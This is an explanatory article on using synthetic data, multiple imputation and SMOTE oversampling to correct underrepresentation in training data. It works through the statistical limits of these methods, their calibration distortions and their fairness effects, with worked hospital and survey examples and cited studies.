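# Can synthetic data correct underrepresentation in training data without hidden distortions?

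## What underrepresentation does, and what synthetic data can add

Synthetic data are examples produced by a statistical or generative model rather than recorded from the world. Organizations use them to share sensitive records, to test software and, increasingly, to fill gaps in the training data for machine learning models. Such gaps are common. A hospital's files may include few patients from a small ethnic group, a portrait collection may include few dark-skinned women, and a survey may include few young men. A model trained on such data often performs poorly for those people. Adding synthetic examples to a real training set is called augmentation. The model that produces the examples is the generator, and the people or situations that the trained model will be used on are its target population.

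A group is underrepresented when its examples are too few or too unvaried for the target population. Several problems fit this description, and they need different remedies. To distinguish them, suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return as emergencies within a month of going home. It has 10,000 past records, 9,800 from group A and 200 from group B. In both groups one patient in ten returned, so the hospital has 980 positive cases from A and only 20 from B.

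### Too few, too light, or missing

If 12 of B's 20 returning patients were short of breath on the day they left, the best estimate is that 60 percent of B's returning patients have this symptom, but with 20 patients the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 11 percentage points. The same calculation on A's 980 cases gives 1.6 points. Copying B's positive records until there are 980 of them will make the software report 1.6 points for B as well, but the estimate will be no more accurate. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care records, says that duplication adds no new information and tends to make a model overfit the minority group, which means treating chance features of those few records as general patterns.

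Having few records hurts a group less when the group has more in common with everyone else. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) models the error on a group as the sum of a term that shrinks as the group's own count grows, a term that shrinks as the whole data set grows, and a floor. If breathlessness raises risk equally in A and B, all 10,000 records help to measure its effect, but if B's baseline risk differs from A's, only B's 200 records help to measure that baseline. When the formula was fitted to real data, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own count in a small image task, but the total count also mattered for predicting book ratings. The estimates varied a good deal, so the formula is more useful for judging how much other groups' records can help a small group than for predicting its error.

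Even if 200 records were plenty, a second problem would remain. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, and B makes up only 2 percent of the average. Suppose one rule is right for 95 percent of A and 60 percent of B, and a second is right for 93 percent of A and 90 percent of B. The first has the higher average accuracy, 94.3 percent to 92.9. If the groups are weighted equally, the second is better, 91.5 percent to 77.5. In this case the data already contain the needed information, but the training objective gives B too little weight. The hospital can fix this by counting each B record 49 times, or by putting 49 copies of it in the file. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), which concerns a clinical heart failure model, notes that the two procedures have the same expected objective.

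CelebA, a standard benchmark of celebrity photographs, shows the effect of weight. One common task is to tell from a photograph whether the person is blond. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that blond women make up 14 percent of the data and blond men 1 percent. A model can therefore do well by using gender as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) attributes this shortcut to such uneven pairing between an attribute and a label. Yet 1 percent of CelebA is still well over a thousand photographs, which is enough to learn from. This may explain why *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found plain rebalancing competitive with more elaborate methods on CelebA and three other benchmarks.

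When reweighting counts each B record 49 times, it also counts every oddity in that record 49 times. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most when a group's share was very small, but less than a better mix of real records would have. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a large neural network early in training, but that this influence fades in later passes if the network can separate the training examples by label. Discarding majority examples, copying minority ones and weighting them can also produce different results in practice, even if their expected objectives are the same. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice among these methods greatly affected accuracy for the worst-served group on two image benchmarks, but hardly changed average accuracy.

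The third fault is the complete absence of some people from the training data. Suppose all 200 B patients came through a clinic that treats nobody over 70, while the target population includes older members of B. Reweighting cannot help, because there are no records of older B patients to weight. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 data sets in *Change is Hard* and sorted the data sets by the kind of mismatch between training and use. Rebalancing the last stage of the model, which turns learned features into a decision, raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 8.1 percentage points where shortcuts were the main problem and by 11.9 where one label was rare. There was no gain where an attribute was rare, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes entirely missing from the training data.

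### Measuring the harm

Overall accuracy is nearly blind to all of this. Suppose the hospital tries its model on new patients in the same proportions as before, with these results:

| Group and outcome | Patients | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, did not return | 8,820 | 8,379 | 95% |
| A, returned | 980 | 784 | 80% |
| B, did not return | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| B, returned | 20 | 12 | 60% |

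The model is right for 93.5 percent of patients. If it missed all 20 returning B patients, it would still be right for 93.3 percent.

Each row of the table is a group-label cell, which contains all the examples that share both a group and a correct label. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst, here 60 percent. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of actual positives the model detects, here 80 percent minus 60 percent, or 20 points. Both figures rest on 20 patients, so two more or two fewer detections among them would move each figure by 10 points.

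A developer can close the gap by making the model worse. If the hospital's model also detected only 60 percent of A's returning patients, the gap would be zero and no B patient would be better off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing fairness methods, applied to classifiers of celebrity faces, narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy for every group. They recommend judging a model by its worst-served group instead. That measure can also mislead, since Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of alarms that are correct).

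A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10 percent of the patients it gives a 10 percent risk should return. Balancing data can easily destroy calibration. Suppose the hospital copies only B's positive records, so that each appears nine times and 180 positives face 180 negatives. The odds of returning in the training data are now nine times too high, and a well-fitted model will give a 50 percent risk to a B patient whose real risk is 10 percent. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* cites earlier research in which oversampling a rare outcome likewise led to overestimated risks. Copying all of B's records equally would have kept the group's rate of return at 10 percent.

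### Where new examples come from

Generators create new records instead of copying existing ones. The simplest method is interpolation: take two similar positive patients, aged 50 and 60, and create a third aged 56, with the other measurements mixed in the same proportion. Image generators learn from existing pictures how to turn random numbers into new pictures. *The Synthetic Mirror* (Momha, 2025) describes two older designs. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. A variational autoencoder learns to compress pictures into short codes, then decodes new codes into new pictures. Diffusion models, a later design, learn to remove noise step by step, so they can generate a picture from pure noise. Language models learn to predict the next word or word fragment from the preceding text, and a developer can ask them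 for a patient history or a survey answer from a person of a given description.

The information a generator draws on may matter more than the method a developer picks. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal from external sources of augmentation. An internal source is a generator trained only on the data set that needs repair (they call this bootstrapped augmentation). An external source also draws on something else, such as another hospital's records, a causal model or a large pretrained model. In the example, an internal generator learns that B patients are under 70 and produces more B patients under 70. Kulynych and colleagues cite recent studies in which internal augmentation did about as well as copying and interpolation, or at most modestly better. They think claims that such generators produce "more representative" data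 probably go too far.

An external source can supply the older B patients if it contains accurate information about them. That condition is demanding, and even real outside data can fail to meet it. In the intensive-care study, adding a whole second source of records lowered test accuracy almost uniformly for patients whose race the data set listed as "Other", while White and Black patients followed the overall trend. Outside data can also account for gains credited to synthetic images. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, cite earlier work in which real images, retrieved from the collection used to train an image generator, matched or beat the generator's own output as training material. In those cases, the benefit came from the outside data, and the synthetic images were one way of delivering it.

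### What a sample can yield

The limit on internal sources is a matter of proof. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, state it in terms of Fisher information, which measures how tightly data can pin down an unknown quantity. Let the unknown be the true share of B patients who return. For 200 independent records and a share near 10 percent, the Fisher information is 200 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 2,200, and one over its square root is the standard error, 2.1 points. Now let a generator learn from those 200 records and produce 9,800 more. Write θ for the true share, X for the real records and S for the synthetic ones. The probability of the whole collection splits into two factors:

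p(X, S | θ) = p(X | θ) × p(S | X)

The generator used only X, so θ does not appear in the second factor. To compute Fisher information, we take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to θ, which eliminates that factor. The 10,000 records together therefore carry the same information about θ as the original 200.

An analyst who forgets this and applies the usual formula to all 10,000 rows will get a standard error of 0.3 points, which is seven times too small. The estimate may be reasonable, but the standard error overstates its precision, and inspecting individual synthetic patients would not reveal the problem.

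A generator does add its designer's assumptions. Dale and colleagues regard augmentation as a way to put prior knowledge into a data set. For example, adding rotated copies of photographs teaches a classifier that orientation doesn't matter. Interpolation also assumes something, that a patient halfway between two patients who returned would have returned too. If the assumption is true, the model learns something it could not have learned from the sample alone, but if it is false, the training set gains errors that look exactly like data.

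Dale and colleagues rightly exclude predictive models from their argument, because a learning algorithm seldom makes the best use of its sample. If three of the 20 returning B patients happen to share an unusual blood count, a flexible model may treat that coincidence as a warning sign. A generator that smooths over such coincidences can weaken their effect on the model. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias, since predictions depend less on chance patterns in the sample and more on the generator's own mistakes. Drawing more synthetic examples removes the random error of drawing them but not the generator's bias, so the benefit levels off.

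Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, worked out how much to rely on synthetic data. They trained models to minimize (1 − λ) times the error on real data plus λ times the error on synthetic data. When λ is near zero, the model fits the noise in the small real sample, and when λ is too high, it learns the generator's distortions, so error on new data falls and then rises as λ increases. In the regression problem they solved exactly, the best number of synthetic examples grows more slowly than the number of real ones, at roughly its three-quarter power, and is larger when the real labels are noisy and the generator is accurate. Experiments on small photographs and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis showed the same fall and rise in error. In a rare group, twenty positive cases are a noisy sample, which is a reason to rely more on synthetic data, but a generator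 trained on those same 20 cases is likely to be least accurate for that group.

Kua and Song tested internal sources on a larger scale, with four kinds of generator, four kinds of classifier and six image collections. Synthetic images raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. They helped most when the classifiers could detect little difference between real and generated pictures and when the classifier had room to improve. Ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips or rotates real pictures, achieved most of the largest gains without any generator. On a set of skin images whose rarest class had 72 training examples, most classifiers did slightly worse with synthetic images than without. However, these figures measure overall accuracy, not accuracy on the rarest class.

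Smoothing is a real but limited benefit, and it can come with invented detail, lost variety and unjustified certainty. The loss of variety worsens when later generators train on the output of earlier ones. A developer who has too few B patients for training often has too few for testing too, and may have no way of noticing these problems. Each use of synthetic data therefore raises three questions: what the examples added to the real sample, what they distorted, and who checked the result on real cases from the target population.

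## Filling in missing survey answers: multiple imputation

In the 1970s survey statisticians began to generate answers for people who had given none. Their main method is multiple imputation, which the American statistician Donald Rubin developed in that decade. *Historic overview*, a section of Stef van Buuren's online textbook on missing data, traces the method to the problem of missing incomes in the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey. The theory later developed for the method describes exactly how much a generated answer is worth and several ways it can mislead.

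In the example used for most of this section, a polling organization draws 1,000 people at random from a small ethnic group and asks them whether they trust their local hospital. Only 100 answer, and 40 of those say yes. The organization knows the names and ages of the other 900, but not their answers.

### Why an answer is missing

The harm done by missing answers depends on what caused them. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore that cause. Textbooks now distinguish three kinds of cause, called missingness mechanisms.

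*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, another section of van Buuren's textbook, defines answers as missing completely at random when everyone's answer has the same chance of being missing. If the post office had lost 900 letters by accident, the 100 people who replied would be a small random sample of the group, and 40 percent would be a fair estimate of the share that trusts the hospital.

Despite its name, "missing at random" allows the chance of a blank to depend on anything the organization has recorded, as long as it doesn't also depend on the missing answer itself once the analyst takes those records into account. In symbols, where R is the pattern of blanks, P(R | observed data, missing data) is the same whatever the missing data are. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people are over 60, and that 80 of them answered, 36 with a yes (45 percent). Of the 800 younger people, only 20 answered,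 4 with a yes (20 percent). If the people who didn't answer resemble those who did in each age band, the right estimate weights the bands by their real sizes: 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 20 = 25 percent. An analyst who ignores age will report 40 percent. The correction raises the standard error from 4.9 percentage points to 7.2, because the estimate for four fifths of the group now depends on 20 answers.

Answers are "missing not at random" when, even among people whose records are alike, the chance of a blank depends on what the answer would have been. For example, people who distrust the hospital may also distrust a pollster who asks about it, and so skip the question.

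Rubin's paper did not contain this list. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that it never mentions "missing completely at random" and instead describes observed data as "observed at random". They also found that later writers had used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition concerned only the pattern of blanks that occurred, while most later ones cover every pattern that might have occurred. Because of this difference, two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, once disagreed about whether a data set with no blanks was missing at random.

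The distinction affects when an analyst may ignore the process that left answers missing. For Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior beliefs, Rubin showed that it is enough for the data to be missing at random, provided that the parameters governing which answers are missing are distinct from those under study. For inferences based on how an estimate would vary from sample to sample, such as ordinary confidence intervals, his general conditions also required the observed data to be observed at random.

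### One guess is too few

Suppose for now that the post office did lose the letters. The quickest fix is to fill in each blank once, with a 40 percent chance of a yes, and analyze the file as if 1,000 people had answered. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. But all the evidence comes from 100 people, so the correct standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval should run from about 30 to 50 percent, but the filled-in file gives 37 to 43. The hospital that counted generated patients as real ones made the same mistake.

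Rubin's remedy was to fill each blank several times. Rubin (1986), in *Basic ideas of multiple imputation for nonresponse*, describes replacing each missing value with a set of possible values that reflect uncertainty about which one to impute. For the poll, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw a plausible yes rate for the group. The 100 real answers make 40 percent the likeliest rate, but 36 or 45 would also fit them well, so the draws scatter around 40 with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points.
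2. Use that rate to draw a yes or a no for each of the 900 silent people.
3. Compute the share of yes answers in the completed file, and the usual variance of that share (the square of its standard error), as if all 1,000 answers were real.
4. Go back to the first step, with a new rate, until there are m completed files.

The average of the m shares is the final estimate. Rubin's combining rule, which Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, sets out in a review of the field, gives its variance:

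T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

T is the total variance, and its square root is the standard error to report. W, the within-imputation variance, is the average of the m variances from step 3. It measures the uncertainty that would remain if everybody had answered. B, the between-imputation variance (not the patient group B), measures how much the m shares differ from one another. It is the sum of their squared distances from their average, divided by m − 1, and it represents the extra uncertainty that the blanks cause. The term B/m accounts for using only m files instead of infinitely many.

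In the poll, W is 0.24 / 1,000, or 0.00024. B has two parts. The drawn rate has a variance of 0.0024 and affects nine tenths of the file, so it contributes 0.9² × 0.0024, or 0.00194. The individual draws of yes and no contribute another 0.00022. With a great many files, T is therefore 0.00024 + 0.00216 = 0.0024, and the standard error is 4.9 points, the same as with the 100 real answers alone. The 900 generated answers add no information, and under this rule they don't make the estimate look more precise than it is.

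If the software skips the first step and uses a rate of 40 percent in every round, only the individual draws vary from file to file, and the standard error comes out at 2.1 points. Murray lists this among procedures that look reasonable but are not "proper", Rubin's term for imputations that lead to valid inference. Drawing replacements straight from the observed answers fails in the same way. So does a neural generator that a developer trains once and then samples many times, since its parameters stay the same from one synthetic file to the next. The developer can compare ten such files to estimate the sampling noise, but will learn almost nothing about how wrong the generator may be.

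Rubin and Schenker found in 1986 that two or three imputations per blank were enough for roughly correct coverage (the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value) when between 10 and 60 percent of answers were missing. The poll is a more extreme case. Five files give a standard error of 5.3 points. Five files are also too few to estimate B well, so Rubin's method widens the interval further, to about 26 to 54 percent. With 20 files, the interval narrows back to roughly 30 to 50 percent.

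Imputation adds no information in the poll, which is the worst case because it has only one question and no other answers to predict from. In most surveys, a person who skips the income question has answered many others, and imputation lets an analyst keep those answers instead of discarding the whole record. It can also correct for uneven response. If the model includes age, the completed files in the earlier example will average about 25 percent yes instead of 40.

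### When the silent people differ

Suppose that only 20 percent of the 900 people who didn't answer would have said yes, and that neither age nor anything else on record explains the difference. Their 180 yes answers plus the 40 real ones make 220 out of 1,000, so the true rate is 22 percent. The interval from 30 to 50 percent misses it by 8 points, even though its width would have been correct if answers had gone missing randomly.

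In this version, 18 percent of those who trust the hospital answered the poll (40 of 220), against 8 percent of those who don't (60 of 780). The organization cannot discover this from its file, because it would have the same 40 yes answers, 60 no answers and 900 blanks if the post office had lost the letters. A bigger poll would make matters worse, because the interval would narrow around the wrong number. With 10,000 people and the same response rates, it would run from 37 to 43 percent, while the true figure is 22 percent.

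The analyst can at least state the assumption. If s is the percentage of nonrespondents who would say yes, the yes rate for all 1,000 people is 4 + 0.9s percent. With no assumption about s, that rate could be anywhere from 4 to 94 percent. The interval from 30 to 50 percent contains the true rate only if s is between about 29 and 51.

Rubin's *A Method for Formalizing Subjective Notions About the Effect on Non-Respondents* (1975) offered a way to do this before he published the theory of missing at random. The analyst describes how nonrespondents might differ, and a Bayesian calculation turns that description into an interval for what the average answer would have been if everyone had responded. An analyst who expected s to be about 30, with a standard deviation of 10, would get an interval of 13 to 49 percent. This interval contains the true value but is too wide to be very useful, and nearly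 all of its width comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the nonrespondents.

Real answers from some of those people would help far more. If interviewers picked 100 of them at random, all 100 responded, and 20 said yes, the estimate would be 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 percent, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Researchers who simulate survey answers with language models use a small human sample for a similar purpose.

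### Relationships the imputer leaves out

Imputation can distort results even when the answers are missing at random. Often an agency fills in the blanks and a separate researcher later analyzes the file. *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input* (Meng, 1994) treats data collection, imputation and analysis as separate phases, each with its own information and judgments. An analysis is uncongenial to the imputation model when it can't be derived from that model. Murray explains that the two are congenial, roughly, if a single Bayesian model would both give the analyst's results on complete data and fill in the blanks as the imputer did.

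Suppose a survey asks people whether they took a job course and whether they found work. In the majority population, 60 percent of those who took the course found work, compared with 40 percent of those who did not. In a minority group, the course made no difference, and 40 percent found work whether or not they took it. The survey has complete answers from 20,000 people in the majority. It also includes 1,000 people in the minority group, but 900 of them left the question about work blank for reasons unrelated to whether they had found work.

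An agency fills those blanks with a model that has one term for group and one for the course, but no term for their interaction (how much the course's effect differs between groups). The model therefore estimates a single course effect for everyone, which is close to 20 points because the majority supplied nearly all the answers. In the completed file, 100 real members of the minority show no effect and 900 generated ones show an effect of 20 points. A researcher who studies the minority will estimate that the course raised employment by about 18 points. The course's effect appears to differ by only 2 points between the groups, when the real difference was 20.

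Making more files will not reveal the error, because they all come from the same model. Their estimates will be similar, so B stays small. Small groups are especially vulnerable to this kind of error, because an agency that chooses its model by overall fit will see little change in that fit when it drops an interaction that concerns one person in twenty.

This problem once threatened the method's reputation. According to the *Historic overview*, the statistician Robert Fay produced counterexamples in 1992 in which multiple imputation gave wrong results, and Meng replied that Fay's imputation models had omitted relationships that the analysis needed. In Murray's summary of the practical advice that came out of the debate, standard intervals are generally safe when the imputer's model is richer than the analyst's, provided that the analyst uses the data efficiently, but carry no guarantee when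 it is poorer. An agency should therefore include as many variables as it can in its imputation model, which also makes the "missing at random" assumption easier to believe.

Disagreement between the two models can also be a good thing. Meng stressed that an agency may have information that outside researchers cannot see, such as confidential records, and that sensible imputations are then typically better than anything the researchers could do with the incomplete file. In *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, Xie and Meng later proposed a cautious variance for uncongenial cases, which essentially adds the within-imputation and between-imputation standard errors instead of the variances. In the poll, that would give 6.2 points instead of 4.9. It would do little for the job course, where the problem is bias. Murray shares the experience of the statistician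 Jerome Reiter that very low coverage comes more often from biased imputations than from a faulty variance formula, often because someone used the software's default settings.

### Files without any real people

Van Buuren's textbook recounts that Rubin suggested in 1993 that agencies publish fully synthetic records in place of confidential ones. These files need a different combining rule. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, gave it as:

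T = (1 + 1/m)B − W

The symbols have the same meanings as before, but W now has a minus sign. Suppose the polling organization publishes many files of 1,000 generated people and draws a new yes rate for each file. The yes shares differ between files because the drawn rates differ (a variance of 0.0024) and because each file is a new sample of 1,000 people (another 0.00024). B is therefore 0.00264 and already includes the sampling noise that W measures. Subtracting W leaves 0.0024, or 4.9 points again, while the rule for survey blanks would count that noise twice and give 5.4. With only a few files, the subtraction can produce a negative variance, which makes no sense. Reiter derived another rule for files in which an agency replaces only some of the values. An analyst therefore has to know how much of a file is real before choosing a formula.

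Today's users often receive a single synthetic file from a neural network, and none of these rules fits that case. Raab and colleagues (2016) proposed a simple correction that multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 + synthetic records / real records). Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, tested whether this correction is enough.

The study treated 45,222 US census records as the whole population, so that the true values were known. It repeated the same procedure 200 times: draw a sample of 5,000, train two generators on it, produce 5,000 synthetic records with each, and compute 95 percent confidence intervals. One generator, Synthpop, builds records variable by variable, mostly with conventional statistical models. The other, CTGAN, is a generative adversarial network designed for tables. The next table shows how often the intervals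 contained the true value.

| Data and standard error | Average age | Effect of age on income |
|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Synthpop, usual | 83.5% | 70.5% |
| Synthpop, corrected | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, usual | 12.2% | 59.4% |
| CTGAN, corrected | 13.2% | 77.2% |

Even for a statistic as simple as average age, the CTGAN intervals missed the true value nearly nine times in ten. Systematic bias explains little of this, since the estimates were only 1.6 percent too low on average, but they varied enormously from one training run to the next. The usual standard error was 94 percent too small, so the real scatter was nearly 16 times as large. The correction widens an interval by only 41 percent when there are equal numbers of real and synthetic records.

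The same researchers also ran simulations with invented patients, described by age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. The synthetic files understated standard errors more when the generator had more real records to learn from. For average age, CTGAN files understated the standard error by 46 percent with 50 real records and by 79 percent with 5,000. The usual formula assumes that errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, but the generator's errors shrank more slowly.

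The CTGAN files also distorted relationships between variables, making the effect of age on death about 98 percent too small. The researchers had tuned CTGAN with a score that compared real and synthetic data one variable at a time and then averaged the results. A file can do well on such a score and still lose the connection between two columns, much as the agency's model lost the interaction in the job-course survey.

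A year later, the group published a partial remedy in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024), which shifts the synthetic values after generation. To correct an average, the data owner generates a very large synthetic file, perhaps a million records, subtracts its average from the real sample's average, and adds the difference to every synthetic value. In simulations, this brought coverage for an average close to 95 percent at every sample size, for both CTGAN and TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables. A similar but more elaborate shift for the effect of one variable on another worked for TVAE but left coverage too low for CTGAN.

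The researchers then treated 19,285 records from a large stroke trial as a population and repeatedly drew samples of 500 to estimate how much aspirin changed the risk of death. Of the first 15 intervals from ordinary synthetic data, 7 missed the true difference, but all 15 contained it after the shift.

They also made synthetic files of a million records using census data. The intervals from the shifted files were about as long as those from the real sample and no shorter, which is consistent with the limit that Dale and colleagues proved for generators with no outside source. The remedy is also awkward to use because whoever makes the file must know in advance which quantity an analyst will estimate and shift the data for it.

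All of these experiments used tables with few variables and two fairly old neural network designs. The 2023 study predicted the same problems for diffusion models and language models but did not test them.

### From estimates to trained models

Much of this also applies to training data. A classifier trained on the completed job-course file will overestimate how much the course helps the minority group. False precision matters even if the classifier reports no standard error, because each row counts in training. Unless the developer gives the generated rows less weight, 900 generated people will together count nine times as much as 100 real ones.

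Prediction and estimation have different aims, though. If each person who didn't answer has a 40 percent chance of saying yes, the best single guess for each is no. Those guesses will be right 60 percent of the time, and no other method will do better on average without more information. But a file completed this way will show a yes rate of 4 percent. Multiple imputation is designed to preserve the spread of answers in the group, even though this makes its guesses about individuals worse. So a synthetic data set that is poor for prediction may be good for estimation, and vice versa.

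The larger difference is how anyone can check the result. A hospital can train one classifier with synthetic patients and one without, then test both on real patients held back from training. If the first makes fewer mistakes, the synthetic patients helped, even if they would have given a poor estimate of an average. Kulynych and colleagues note that a developer may well have the hundreds of real cases needed for such a test but not the thousands needed for training. The statistical repairs are less useful here, since the shifting method of Decruyenaere and colleagues does not extend to predictions.

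A population estimate can't be tested this way, because nobody knows the true value. Kulynych and colleagues discuss a proposal to rescue clinical trials that recruit too few patients by adding synthetic "digital twins" of the patients they have. Its proponents tested the idea in replication studies, where they could compare the augmented result with a known one. A trial that is actually short of patients has no known result to compare with. Kulynych and colleagues object that ordinary confidence intervals computed from a mix of real and synthetic patients are not guaranteed to be valid.

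Testing on held-out cases protects a developer only if those cases come from the target population. Suppose the polling organization trains a model on some of the 100 people who answered and tests it on the rest. A model that gives everyone a 40 percent chance of trusting the hospital will look well calibrated, but its estimate for the group as a whole will be 18 points too high. The test won't reveal the error because the people who didn't answer are missing from both the training data and the test data. To find the error, the organization would need answers from some of those people, which it could also use to correct the population estimate.

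## Oversampling rare cases in tabular records

Oversampling adds records of people who never existed, whereas multiple imputation completes the records of real people. Developers usually oversample because the outcome they want to predict is rare, such as a patient's return, a loan default or a fraudulent payment. The best-known method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), dates from 2002. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 34,000 works that cite the original paper, half of them outside computer science. Medicine was the largest field in their random sample of applications. Of the 110 applications they read in full, only two included a check of whether the predicted probabilities were right, although balancing a data set distorts those probabilities in a predictable way.

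### How SMOTE makes a record

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, gave this procedure:

1. Choose a real record with the rare outcome.
2. Find its nearest neighbors, usually five, among the other records with that outcome.
3. Pick one of these neighbors at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and place a new record that fraction of the way from the chosen record to the neighbor.

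The new record is x + λ(z − x), where x is the chosen record and z is its neighbor. In the earlier example, patients aged 50 and 60 produced one aged 56, so λ was 0.6. SMOTE automatically gives every new record the rare outcome.

Chawla and colleagues compared interpolation with plain copying on mammography records, using decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. At high rates of oversampling, copying produced much larger trees that recognized fewer of the rare cases. A tree can isolate each copied record in its own small region, while interpolated records fill the space between real ones and tend to produce broader rules.

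However, the space between two real cases may contain no others of the same class. Suppose 16 of the hospital's 20 returning B patients had dangerously low potassium, four had dangerously high potassium, and their records are otherwise alike. Each of the four has only three others of its kind, so at least two of its five nearest neighbors are patients with low potassium. A synthetic patient halfway between levels of 2.8 and 6.2 would have a healthy level of 4.5, but SMOTE would label that patient as one who returns. With 200 returning patients in the same proportions, each would have plenty of neighbors with the same problem. The risk of such mistakes is therefore greatest when real cases are scarce, which is also when developers most want more data.

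Developers can test for this without training a classifier. Intharah and colleagues describe a check by Hassanat and colleagues, who hid some of the common cases and oversampled the rare ones using the remaining data. They then counted the synthetic rare cases whose nearest real record was a hidden common one. This happened often, though the evidence comes from a single research group. Only 6 of the 71 experimental studies in the review examined the resampled data directly.

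Interpolation also makes the rare cases too similar to one another. If the neighbor were a random member of the group, each measurement in the synthetic records would have only two thirds of its real variance, because averaging pulls extreme values toward the middle. Choosing near neighbors reduces this loss, but in tables with very many columns the nearest record may be barely closer than any other. The review cites Blagus and Lusa (2013), who found that in such data SMOTE preserved the averages but reduced the variation and made the records correlated. It also cites a proof by Sakho and colleagues (2026) that SMOTE places almost no records near the edge of the rare group's range, so it helps the most unusual cases least.

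SMOTE can also expose real patients. It places every synthetic record on a line between two real ones, so a point where several of these lines meet is likely to be a real patient's record. According to the review, Ganev and colleagues (2026) used this to recover an average of 85 percent of the real rare-class records from SMOTE-generated files, with no false identifications.

### Why balancing inflates risk

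Even perfect synthetic cases would distort predicted risks. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the outcome are the product of two factors: the odds in the data set as a whole, and how much more common the patient's features are among people with the outcome than among people without it. Good synthetic cases leave the second factor alone and change the first. If π is the outcome's original share of the data and π′ its share after balancing,

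new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Oversampling an outcome from 5 percent of records to 50 percent changes the overall odds from 1:19 to 1:1, which multiplies every patient's odds by 19.

| True risk | Risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

The order of the patients stays the same, so a cutoff of 50 percent on the balanced model selects exactly the patients that a cutoff of 5 percent would select on the original one. A developer who leaves the cutoff at 50 percent will see the balanced model detect many more rare cases and may credit the synthetic records, although lowering the original model's cutoff to 5 percent would have detected the same cases.

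Balancing outcomes separately within each group can distort risk estimates more in one group than in another. If 10 percent of patients in group A and 5 percent in group B return, balancing multiplies the odds of return by 9 in A and by 19 in B. For a patient whose true risk is 10 percent, a model that can tell the groups apart will then estimate a risk of 50 percent in group A and 68 percent in group B.

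### What happened in clinical models

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion in data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumor in or near an ovary. The tumor was malignant in 658 of them, or 20 percent. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to four fifths of the records, using age, the tumor's largest diameter and its number of papillary growths, and tested them on the rest. They used the training data as they were and in three balanced versions: one discarded benign cases, one copied malignant cases and one added malignant cases made by SMOTE.

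All the models ranked the test patients about equally well. Their AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with cancer a higher risk than a random patient without it, was 0.79 to 0.80. The models trained on the original data were well calibrated, but after balancing, the predicted odds were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. The training data contained 2,177 benign cases and 518 malignant ones, so the formula predicts a factor of 4.2.

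At a cutoff of 50 percent, the unbalanced models detected about 30 percent of the cancers. The balanced models detected 69 to 75 percent and correctly cleared 74 to 78 percent of the women with benign tumors. The unbalanced models performed in the same ranges once the researchers lowered the cutoff to 19.2 percent, the share of malignant tumors in the training data. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which rises with each cancer found and falls with each unnecessary treatment by an amount that depends on the cutoff. At cutoffs of 30 percent or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better.

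The same study simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with 2,500 or 5,000 training records, 3 to 24 predictors, and an outcome that affected 30, 10 or 1 percent of people. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. When the outcome affected 1 percent of people, the typical balanced model gave odds at least 90 times too high; the predicted factor was 99. The simulations somewhat favored the unbalanced models because the outcomes came from a logistic formula, which a logistic regression can learn without balancing.

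Van den Goorbergh and colleagues recalibrated each balanced model by keeping its coefficients and refitting its constant term to the original, unbalanced records. This removed the average error in all but one extreme scenario. However, SMOTE had also made high predicted risks too high and low ones too low, which a new constant term cannot correct. The researchers concluded that balancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if balancing improves the ranking.

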